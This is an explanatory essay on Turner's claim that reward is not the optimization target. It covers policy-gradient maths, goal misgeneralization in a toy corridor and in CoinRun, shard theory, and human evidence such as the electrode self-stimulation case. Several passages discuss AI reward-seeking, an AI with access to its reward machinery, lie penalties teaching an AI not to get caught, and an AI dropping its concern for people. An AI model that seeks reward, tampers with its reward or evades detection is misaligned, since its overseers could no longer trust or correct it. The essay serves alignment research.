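Changing the weights changes how likely each episode is, but not the return that goes with it. So the gradient acts only on $P_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient of the sum is the expected value of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend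 on the weights. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The expectation is an average over episodes that the current policy produces, which the algorithm estimates by running a batch of them. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the action just taken more likely. The return is a single number that multiplies this direction, so a large return makes the actions in that episode much more likely, a return of zero has no effect, and a negative return makes them less likely. Most versions first subtract a typical return, so that only better-than-usual episodes strengthen their actions.

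The reward function enters the update only through that multiplier. The algorithm never differentiates the function or shows its code to the network, and it evaluates the function only on episodes that happened. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner remarks that the trained network would be the same if someone overwrote the reward function after each update and restored it before the next.

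Suppose two reward functions give the same number for every episode that occurs in a training run. If we train one network with each function, using the same starting weights and random draws, the first batch of episodes is identical for both. The rewards and the update are therefore identical, so the second batch is too, and so on to the end of training. The two final networks match exactly, however much the reward functions disagree about episodes that never occurred.

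The left side of the equation is the gradient of expected return, so on average each small step does push the policy towards more reward in the situations it meets. Turner doesn't dispute this, but he denies that the resulting network must aim for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. To show that training could go either way, he describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza. Those thoughts might be that friends are fun and the shop is nearby. But if the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought gets stronger, and the person moves a little closer to caring about reward itself.

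The same distinction applies to losses. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope on GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text with as little error as possible. Pope observes that it is easy to prompt GPT-3 to pick out hard examples for its own further training, even though easy examples would keep its errors lower. This is an informal example, not an experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is trying to minimize its loss over time.

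### A coin at the end of a corridor

A very small network shows how training can settle on the wrong goal with a correct reward. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and goes either left or right. The coin always lies at the right end, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Its tendency to go right is

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

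The coin cue $x_1$ is 1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The right-end cue $x_2$ is always 2, perhaps because that end has a bright window that is easier to see than the coin. Both weights start at zero.

When the agent goes left, it gets no reward and the weights don't change. When it goes right, the policy gradient adds $\eta\,(1 - P)\,x_1$ to the first weight and $\eta\,(1 - P)\,x_2$ to the second, where $\eta$ is the step size. Because $x_2$ is twice $x_1$, the second weight always grows twice as fast. Its contribution to the decision is four times as large, because the network multiplies a weight twice as large by a cue twice as large.

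Suppose training continues until $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. Then $z = 1 + 4 = 5$, and the agent goes right 99.3% of the time. Now someone moves the coin to the left end, so that $x_1 = -1$. The tendency becomes $z = -1 + 4 = 3$, and the agent still goes right, away from the coin, 95.3% of the time. More training in the original corridor makes this worse. If it doubles both weights, the figure rises to 99.8%.

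"Reward the coin" and "reward the right end" give the same number in every training episode, so they produce the same network. The designers' reward function may correctly give 1 for a coin on the left and 0 for an empty right end, but those values have no effect because neither case occurs in training. The strengths of the cues determined the outcome. If the coin cue had been 2 and the window cue 1, the same reward would have produced an agent that follows the coin. Researchers have run a version of this experiment with a real network in the video game CoinRun.

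More varied training solves the problem in this corridor. If the coin lies on the left in half of the episodes, going right to a coin on the right still strengthens both weights, but going left to a coin on the left strengthens the coin weight and weakens the window weight. Starting from zero, the changes to the window weight cancel on average while the coin weight keeps growing. How the reward function scores left-hand coins now affects the network because training includes them. In general, varied training data narrows the gap between what a reward function describes and what a network learns because each new kind of situation can rule out some goals that fitted the earlier ones, as the silver coin and the yellow ball did in the gold-coin maze.

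### Rewarding progress

If a reward is a tool for shaping a network, it needn't describe the final goal. Reward shaping means rewarding steps toward that goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer has no lasting interest in lifted paws, but the treats get the dog closer to standing. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says he thinks practitioners usually see a reward as expressing how good a state or action is, and he calls shaping the most prominent exception.

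Shaping is useful because a reward that comes only at the end may come too rarely. Stretch the corridor so that the coin is ten steps away, and an agent that wanders at random will seldom reach it, leaving the update with little to work on. A designer can add 0.1 for each step towards the coin and subtract 0.1 for each step away. In general, if $\Phi(s)$ measures progress in state $s$, the additions over an episode cancel except at the two ends:

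$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every route to the coin, however indirect, therefore earns the same extra 1 point, for a total of 2. The best policies are unchanged, but the agent finds them sooner. The two reward functions serve the same purpose, but the one that looks less like a plain description of the goal trains the agent better.

The subtraction is easy to leave out, and without it an agent that shuffles back and forth for 1,000 steps collects 50 points, against 2 for walking straight to the coin. People make this kind of mistake even when they don't intend to shape anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Shaping therefore supports Turner's claim that the chisel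 need not look like the statue, but designers still need to be careful about where the reward is highest, because an agent that keeps exploring may well find the shuffle. The dog trainer avoids the problem by stopping the treats for lifted paws once the dog can stand. That schedule is easier to interpret as a series of pushes on the dog's behaviour than as a statement of what the trainer wants.

### Whether the two objectives can be compared

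*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*, a post from 2022, objects that there is no gap to close between the base objective and the mesa-objective, because the two are functions over different things. The base objective scores whole systems, since the learning algorithm uses it to choose among them. The mesa-objective scores the plans or outputs that one of those systems considers:

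$$f: \text{systems} \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad g: \text{plans} \to \mathbb{R}$$

A base objective and a mesa-objective have no inputs in common, so one can't ask whether they give the same input the same score. The post concludes that agreement between the two has no general meaning. Whenever a trained network runs its own search, people have to accept that it pursues an objective they did not design.

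One reply in the comments imagines two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each robot ranks only its own actions, so by the same reasoning their aims could not conflict. But they obviously do, as we can see by comparing the states of the world each robot prefers.

Another reply shows how to make the comparison. Suppose the base objective is an average, over training situations $x$ drawn from a distribution $\nu$, of a score $u^*$ for the output that system $m$ gives:

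$$f(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}\left[u^*(x, m(x))\right]$$

Suppose also that each internal plan leads to a definite output. We can then define $u_m(x, o)$ as the highest mesa-objective score of any plan that leads to output $o$ in situation $x$. Since $u^*$ and $u_m$ are both functions of a situation and an output, we can check whether they agree. Ordinary training usually meets the first condition, because it scores systems by what they do in particular situations.

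The objection therefore fails as a proof that agreement is impossible. But the construction also exposes a difficulty that the corridor example hinted at. "Reward the coin" and "reward the right end" are different choices of $u^*$, yet they give the same $f$ when every training coin lies on the right. Whether an agent that goes right is inner-aligned after the coin moves depends on which $u^*$ we compare it with, and the quantity that drove training doesn't determine which one to use. The designers have to refer to the reward function they wrote down, including the rewards it assigns in cases that had no influence on the network. It is meaningful to ask for agreement beyond the training data, but this is agreement with a description whose unused parts are inaccessible to the training process.

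In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx proposes treating reward signals as information about what is valuable, not as a target or as value itself. An agent built on that idea could discount a reward it had reason to think mistaken. A plain policy-gradient update has no step for this, because it multiplies the change to the network by the reward whether or not the reward is correct.

### Whether training favours reward-seekers

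The critics who commented on *Reward is not the optimization target* mostly accepted that reward isn't the network's aim simply by definition, but they thought training would tend to make it the aim. A network that takes whatever action it expects to be rewarded will score about as well as one that tries to complete the task, and better wherever the grading is wrong. Gradient descent favours whatever scores better, so this advantage is a reason to expect reward-seeking. Perfect grading would remove the advantage, but human raters don't grade perfectly, and an AI that answers questions for them can nearly always gain a little by working out which answer they will like.

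Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as finishing the task, so it doesn't favor reward-seekers in particular. Turner also argues that an update can only strengthen what the policy already does at least occasionally.

A simple case shows how these considerations combine. Suppose an agent has two strategies, and uses the reward-predicting one with probability $p$. That strategy earns $\Delta$ more reward on average. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of using it, then

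$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The critics' argument concerns $\Delta$, which is positive whenever the grader makes mistakes that the agent can predict, while Turner's second reply concerns $p$. Suppose $\Delta = 0.05$ and the step size is 1. An agent that starts by using the strategy once in 1,000 episodes needs about 20,000 episodes of average updates to reach using it half the time. An agent that starts at once in a million needs about 20 million. The average update always makes the strategy more likely, so the critics are right about the direction of training in this system, but Turner may still be right that training ends before the strategy becomes common.

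In a real network, gradient descent can build a new strategy out of parts and isn't limited to choosing between two ready-made ones. One critic asked why, on Turner's account, GPT-3 would ever have begun to use the meanings of words when it started with only statistical associations. Turner answered that a prediction loss, unlike a reward, gives exact gradients towards the desired output. But he also revised the essay in November 2022. In the original, he had described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, which he granted is not true in general. In the revised version, he describes it as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

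Turner also objects to the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they require the agent to explore enough to find whatever gives the most reward. If such a theorem applied to people, he writes, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In the comments, he describes an agent that has learned to like raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it likes, it can stay out of the maze, so it never gets the reward and is never updated on it. A critic replied that such an agent can also foresee the larger reward, and that any sensible planner would go and get it. Both arguments assume an answer to the original question of how training makes an agent rank possible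 futures. The agent stays out if it ranks them by raspberries and goes in if it ranks them by predicted reward.

Broad training makes the critics' case stronger. Suppose an agent learns ten tasks. Each task has its own cue, and all ten share another cue that indicates what the grader will score highly. If all the cues are equally strong and the weights start at zero, each rewarded episode increases the shared cue's weight as much as that of the task's own cue. After equal practice on every task, the shared cue's weight is ten times as large as any other. Turner acknowledged this possibility in the essay, though he added that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. Varied data helps by removing goals that match the reward only in a narrow setting, such as going to the right end, but it also favors the goal of doing what will score well, which matches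 the reward in every setting by construction. Where the grading is wrong, that goal matches the reward better than the one the designers intended.

The shared cue has to exist before training can strengthen it. Turner had expected agents to form other values first and learn about reward later, as people do. But a language model learns about reward during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since withdrawn the argument that reward-seeking would develop too late to become a main goal. Pretraining may raise the starting value of $p$ in the equation, though we can't calculate that value from the update rule.

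### Hard tasks and learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason to think that training will produce something more unified than a pile of habits. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that applies $x$ bits of search by itself in whatever situation it meets. It must divide the rest among the $N$ kinds. The optimization available in each situation is then

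$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, a function invented for illustration. With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 5$, and ready-made tuning supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits. With 50 kinds, the best choice is $x = 25$, and tuning supplies only 7.5 of 32.5. The more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of building a network that works things out on the spot.

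They also argue that a learning algorithm that prefers simple solutions might find a general method for solving mazes even if it trains on only one long maze, because the method takes less space to write down than a list of every turn.

Hubinger and colleagues point out limits to both arguments. They call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. A penalty on computing time would also favour stored habits over search. To find out whether real networks learn to plan, researchers have to look inside them.

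If the argument is right, it counts against the idea that training on hard tasks will give an agent only local habits. It doesn't show what the agent will search for. In a new building with the coin elsewhere, a planner that had learned to look for the right-hand end would reach the wrong place more reliably than a bundle of habits would.

### Two descriptions of one process

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner reports that Rohin Shah likes to compare the two descriptions of training to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. The Newtonian description is that training optimizes a network to get high reward. The quantum description is that rewards supply a sequence of gradients on the data the network is actually trained on, and each gradient changes how the network will behave in other situations. The quantum description is more accurate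 but much harder to reason with. Shah objects to people who use the Newtonian one and forget that it is an approximation.

Turner agrees that someone training a chess program can use the simpler description, rewarding wins and ignoring the details. But physicists know roughly where Newtonian mechanics stops being accurate, and nobody has a comparable rule for where the simpler description of networks fails. In the corridor, that description is enough to predict correctly that the agent will collect the coin during training. Once the coin moves, predicting the agent's behavior also requires an assumption about which goal it has learned.

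The quality of the reward still matters under the more faithful description. Turner quotes Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who considers the objective function the most powerful tool designers have because samples from it shape an agent's motivations. Ngo thinks the function's extreme values, which never come up in training, matter less. A critic of the earlier essay argued that nobody needs a full theory of how rewards turn into goals to suspect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner accepts this but rejects the demand for a reward that stays correct far outside ordinary experience. The update rule supports him to the extent that training never reaches those cases, but an AI that acts in the world while it is still learning may reach some of them.

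The mathematics establishes only the narrow version of Turner's thesis given in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), that a policy trained by current reinforcement learning methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. The corridor agent is enough to prove that. Turner's stronger claim, that capable agents probably won't have reward as their main goal, needs evidence about real networks. Olli Järviniemi praised Turner's essay in a review, then retracted the review and later restored it with a clarification. He still thought it important that reward is not the target by definition, but he also considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely and entirely compatible with the essay's basic point.

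The update rule also isn't enough to predict which of the goals that fit the training data a network will learn, because that depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the data. In the corridor example, one can find the answer by looking at two numbers. With a network of billions of weights, people have to train it and then see what it does when they move the coin. Turner also accepted an experimental test of his own approach, writing in December 2022 that he would become more pessimistic about it if, within about a year, he had no experimentally confirmed insights that depended on thinking of loss as a chisel.

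## Evidence from human and animal learning

Turner's evidence on what real learners come to want is mostly about people. A human brain is a large network that learns partly from internal reward signals, and billions of brains have done so in slightly different circumstances. He argues that if learning from reward usually produced minds that care mainly about reward, people would care mainly about reward, and they don't.

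Researchers also draw lessons about AI from people by comparing training with evolution. This comparison supports different conclusions from the earlier one, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Evolution and a single lifetime

In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the training process and humans are its product. Selection favours genes that spread, yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone's main goal is to copy their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others treat this as a precedent, in which strong optimization for one thing produced minds that want other things.

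Turner and Quintin Pope rely on evidence from learning within a person's lifetime. The person's reward circuitry does the training, and their values are the result. Evolution built the circuitry, but Turner thinks we can ignore that here and suggests imagining that the brain teleported into existence.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how little evolution resembles a training run. The animals of one generation collectively go through many billions of learning steps. Then they die, everything they learned is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. A training run keeps each change to the weights and builds on it, much as a brain builds on what it learns during its life. AI training also differs from brain development, but less than it differs from evolution.

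People also draw opposite lessons from evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* denies that fitness was evolution's target, and concludes that if the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts people as a success by evolution's own standard. It argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out that way, such as the ruins of elephant cities.

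The missing ruins would be good evidence only if many species had become that intelligent. A large human population also doesn't show that people want to spread their genes, since they can spread them while pursuing other things. Turner uses evolution only to show that a process can select strongly for something without producing a mind that wants it, and he considers the analogy loose. The analogy probably can't support much more than that.

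### How a friend's smile becomes a value

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of the lifetime process. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates it with friendship. Seeing a friend smile activates the reward centre in a person's brain. As in Turner's pizza story, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a "friendship shard" that becomes active when friends are involved.

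Pope and Turner's original essay gives the example of a baby who enjoys juice. The reward first strengthens the baby's tendency to grab a juice pouch within reach, then to move around to find the pouch, and eventually to think about where it might be. The baby now makes plans about juice, although its brain never adopted a rule for scoring plans.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as largely a trained network, and the subcortex beneath it as the source of hardwired reinforcement. We can then ask how a person's values would change if we varied their experiences or what the subcortex reinforces. A designer has to answer a very similar question about a network and its reward function.

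Psychology supports some of this. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a particular cue. But it also finds that the theory omits top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to their original contexts. For example, a woman who gives up meat after reading about farming will refuse it in restaurants she has never visited, even though she was never rewarded for refusing it there. If people often learn values this way, human values could be more unified than the word "shard" suggests.

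### The soldier and the geese

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner denies that people act to maximize any simple function of their internal reward events. He also denies that they strictly care about whatever triggers those events. Someone who likes sugar, for instance, may be happy with artificial sweetener.

Turner's starkest example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. The blast will destroy the soldier's reward circuitry, so he isn't choosing the most reliable way to activate it. Turner infers that past rewards taught the soldier to protect his friends, and that he now does so even when no reward can follow. In inner/outer terms, the soldier's values are inner alignment failures with respect to the reward circuitry that produced them.

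Turner acknowledges a complication in a footnote to the essay. He once played the video game *Untitled Goose Game* with his girlfriend, and his affection for her extended to geese. He infers that he now finds it rewarding just to think about geese. If the things people value generally become rewarding to think about, then what people value will closely match what they find rewarding, which makes it harder to claim that people don't pursue reward.

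A standard model called temporal-difference learning shows how the spillover could work. Let $V$ be the amount of reward that the brain expects after some experience, and let $\alpha$ be a learning rate. Each evening of geese followed by pleasant company changes the value of geese as follows:

$$V(\text{geese}) \leftarrow V(\text{geese}) + \alpha\left[r + V(\text{company}) - V(\text{geese})\right]$$

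Suppose geese give no reward ($r = 0$), the company has a value of 1, geese start with a value of 0, and $\alpha = 0.1$. After ten evenings, geese have a value of 0.65, although no innate circuit responds to them. If the player then meets geese ten times with nothing pleasant afterwards, that value falls to 0.23. So a value that only predicts reward fades when the reward repeatedly doesn't come.

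The soldier's case can't provide this test, because he dies before his brain could correct any mistaken forecast of reward. Perhaps the thought of saving his friends appealed to him because similar thoughts had led to gratitude and belonging. His case is good evidence that people don't calculate their total future reward and choose the action that yields the most, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that human motivation consists of learned guesses about reward, some of them badly wrong. Better evidence would come from people who keep caring about something for many years while it brings them little reward, but it is hard to tell from outside how rewarding anyone's life feels.

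### The woman with the electrode

Turner also describes a case from *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986). A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. According to passages quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break. She also had attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity.

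Turner concludes that this is what happens when someone optimizes the human reward circuitry fairly competently. The circuitry is not "outer-aligned", because maximizing its signal doesn't produce a good life, or even many descendants. Yet it helps produce loving parents and good friends. Pope similarly says that the person with the most reward activation per day won't be Bill Gates or some genius physicist.

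David Udell, another contributor to shard theory, compares demanding a perfect reward to designing a childhood in which even the most brilliant prodigy could never succeed at anything undesirable. Ordinary parents don't try to do this, and a child can safely be rewarded for some behaviour that nobody would want in a very capable adult.

The electrode case does not isolate the effect of reward, however. Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation increased glucose use in both halves of the brain, so it did much more than raise a single signal. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

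This case also weakens Turner's claim that nobody has ever seen inner alignment happen. With direct access to intense stimulation, the woman came close to living for it. She was probably not fully aligned with it, since she still cared enough about other things to ask for help. But if her family's values differ from her behaviour partly because they had no such access, then ordinary people's lack of reward-seeking reflects their circumstances as well as how they learned. This agrees with the policy-gradient equation, in which a reward has no effect until the learner receives it. An AI that can reach the machinery that computes its reward may be in the woman's position more often than people are.

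Addiction provides more common cases, though neuroscientists disagree about what they show. *Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* (Gola and Draps, 2018) describes two theories about the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system. According to incentive salience theory, it becomes more active when an addicted person anticipates the reward. According to reward deficiency theory, it responds more weakly than normal. Incentive salience sounds rather like a shard, since a cue triggers a strong learned pull towards a particular thing. Reward deficiency may fit someone trying to make up for a lack of reward. Neither theory describes a general maximizer of reward, but in both, reward matters more to the addicted person's choices than Turner's soldier example would suggest.

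### An agent with several values

People care about their families, sex, art, coffee and much else, and nobody has managed to reduce all this to one quantity. Turner takes this as a reason to doubt that an AI must care exclusively about one perfect objective. If an AI cares strongly about both people and paperclips, and still does after thinking it over, he expects it to protect people and make paperclips.

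He adds that an agent can often serve two values with fewer resources by pursuing them together. Suppose someone has £100 for bananas and apples, and a trip to the shop costs £20. If they split the money equally into a fund for each fruit, and each fund pays for its own trip, they can spend £30 on each fruit. If they buy both on one trip, they can spend £40 on each. Such savings favor cooperation among an agent's values.

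But some values compete for the same thing, such as a piece of land that can hold either houses or a paperclip factory. Turner also admits that a weak value may not survive. If his only aversion to spiders were a reaction to seeing one, he might decide it was silly and use therapy to remove it. Similarly, an AI with many values might decide its concern for people was an inconvenient habit. He therefore expects total failure to be easier to prevent, and total success harder to achieve, than the usual picture suggests.

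Humans show that a capable mind can have many values and that other people can usually live with the result. This doesn't show that the values are enough by themselves, because people also live under laws and depend on one another's goodwill. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutions that constrain people. People who needed no one's help and feared no punishment would be better evidence about a very powerful AI, but there are few of them to study.

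### How much one bit is worth

Turner uses a principle called conservation of expected evidence to argue that the human case should change people's minds. If we had found that people want to maximize the output of a circuit in their brains, and that this circuit faithfully represents their motivations, the inner/outer approach would have looked more promising. Finding the opposite must therefore make it look less promising.

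He compares two hypotheses. One is that inner alignment is a good and feasible way to give an AI certain human-compatible values. The other is that an inner alignment failure is the appropriate way to do it. Turner guesses that the human evidence is worth "around a bit or so" against inner/outer. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that the evidence is twice as probable if the failure hypothesis is true. For someone who starts out 80% confident in the inner/outer approach, the odds change as follows:

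$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67%, so this person still favours the approach. Someone who starts at 50% drops to 33%.

We can check whether the ratio is reasonable by considering how much the opposite finding would have changed someone's estimate. Suppose the probability of finding that people aren't reward-maximizers is 90% under the failure hypothesis and 45% under the inner-alignment hypothesis. Then the person who started at 80% would have risen to about 96% if people had turned out to live for reward. Anyone who would have raised their estimate much less should use a ratio closer to 1.

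Turner describes the human evidence as coming from "billions and billions" of cases, but people have nearly the same genes and brain design, so they are more like one experiment repeated billions of times. If even ten people each provided an independent bit, the odds of 4 to 1 would become 4 to 1,024, and the person's confidence would fall from 80% to 0.4%. The repetition shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular upbringing, but not what other designs would do. As the overview of shard theory acknowledges, people are the only existing example of generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement. Turner's guess of about one bit already allows for much of this.

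His claim that inner alignment failure is the only method known to produce human-compatible values has a more serious problem. Human values are whatever values this process gave humans. If a species of intelligent crows really did live for their reward signals, they would call the result crow values, and they could truthfully say that inner alignment is the only known way to produce crow-compatible values. So it is partly true by definition that the process produced human values, and this is no evidence about which process engineers should use.

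Some of the evidence survives this objection. People could have cared only about their own reward, but most also care about friends, children and dogs, which shows that learning from reward can produce such values. But evolution may have selected against minds that care only about reward, since someone who spent all day stimulating their brain's reward system with an electrode would raise few children. If so, we would expect people to care about other things even if engineers could easily build an inner-aligned AI.

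AI training also differs from brain development. A commenter on a post about AI rewards suggests that a language model's pretraining supplies possible behaviours from which reinforcement later selects. Turner grants that brains and AI systems may be inclined to learn different things, but thinks the evidence counts against inner/outer even after averaging over the possible differences. He is right, though the differences make the evidence weaker. If there is a 50% chance that brains are too different to be informative, and the likelihood ratio is 2 otherwise, then the probability of the evidence under the inner-alignment hypothesis rises from 45% to 67.5%. The overall ratio falls to about 1.33, and the person who started at 80% ends at 75%.

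The two hypotheses also leave out the possibilities that both methods work or that neither does. Still, since Pope thinks human values come from inner alignment failures, he would first learn which failures produce which values, then try to cause one that gives an AI human-compatible values. He complains that researchers have instead excluded this set of possible solutions. He suspects that alignment looks so hard partly because they assume that human values form in a complicated way and that every inner alignment failure is a problem.

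One reviewer of Turner's essay accepted that losses shape a network without defining its goals, but thought this made alignment harder because designers have even less control over the result. The human case doesn't answer this objection, since parents know a great deal about their children and have years to influence them, yet still can't reliably choose their values. Human development is good evidence that decent values can form without inner alignment, but weak evidence that anyone can reliably produce the values they want.

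### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, attributes a larger role to the brain's reward circuitry. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he locates the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and most of the learning in other areas such as the cortex and basal ganglia. The reward function consists of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating good when a person is hungry.

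In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, Byrnes explains how a brain-like AI would work on this model. The AI's learning system comes up with a thought, such as a plan to phone a friend. Other learned parts, which he calls Thought Assessors, predict what signals the thought will eventually bring from the innate part, the Steering Subsystem. The most important prediction is how much reward will follow. If the thought looks promising, the AI keeps it and builds on it, and otherwise it looks for another. The actual signals later correct the predictions.

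He then redefines both alignment terms to fit this model. Outer alignment means the Steering Subsystem gives high rewards when the AI does what its designers intended. Inner alignment means the guessed value of a plan matches the reward the plan would actually bring. He warns that most people use these terms with the comparison to evolution in mind, and that his usage hasn't caught on much.

By this definition, inner alignment is a matter of degree, and brains constantly move towards it because their assessors learn to predict reward. For example, a hungry man who expects to enjoy his dinner is usually right. The soldier is still misaligned, since the reward his brain associates with saving his friends will never come. But innate social drives may have produced the rewards that taught him to protect them, in which case his loyalty wouldn't be just an accident of learning.

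Byrnes observes that the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following "at least, sometimes", and concludes that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. With the wrong reward function, he expects a powerful AI that learns by reinforcement to be callously indifferent to whether people live or die, just as a program that learns board games would become superb at losing if its reward were reversed. The obvious next step is to find out what is special about the human reward function, and he has proposals for AI rewards that start from that question.

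This account and shard theory both need some social instincts. In the friendship example, the process starts when a friend's smile activates a reward centre. Without an innate response like this, nothing would have strengthened the thought of meeting the friend. The two accounts differ over how much of our concern for others comes from the circuitry and how much from experience. Inherited differences in temperament don't settle this, since genes could affect either the rewards or how a person learns from them. Knowing how the social drives work in detail would help, but Byrnes says his hypotheses about them still need much more experimental data.

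The comparison also assumes that brains do reinforcement learning. Byrnes said that neuroscientists dispute this and that much depends on the definition. Brains probably don't run the algorithms that AI researchers currently call reinforcement learning, but they do fit a broader definition based on Thorndike's law of effect, the finding that animals tend to repeat actions with satisfying results. If brains learn to predict the consequences of plans, as in Byrnes's model, they fall outside the class of methods to which Turner limited his argument about reward in 2023. The human example then can't directly confirm that argument, although it is still evidence about what rewards can do to a capable learner.

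Byrnes keeps the terms "outer" and "inner" but doubts that they name two separate problems with separate solutions. For example, designers can only penalize an AI for lies that someone catches, so the penalty may just teach it not to get caught. As with the reward button in the gold-coin maze, the designer could work on the reward or on what the AI learns from it. Byrnes thinks that tools for seeing what goes on inside a network would help with both.

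## Experiments that vary the training signal

Researchers can train the same network repeatedly and change one thing each time. This lets them test Turner's claims about training more directly than they could by studying human lives, since nobody can raise the same child twice with different rewards. They can keep the reward fixed and vary the situations, the order of training or the instructions, or they can change only the reward.

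### A coin in the wrong place

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the enemies and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct for all of these levels, so the failure didn't come from a mistake in the reward.

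An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't look for the coin, and it kept heading to the right after passing it.

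A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because an agent that gets stuck also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is following some rule $d$ that has no particular goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

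Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward function or rule was initially. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world where the researchers could calculate both, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got lost when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07.

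This definition depends only on behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The CoinRun agent therefore may not be inner misaligned in the strict 2019 sense, though it fits the looser meaning of the term well.

The agent's goal is also hard to identify. The training method uses two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the wall. If the actor had also valued the wall, it would have stayed there, but it walked through all 114 times. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so they had learned different substitutes for the reward function.

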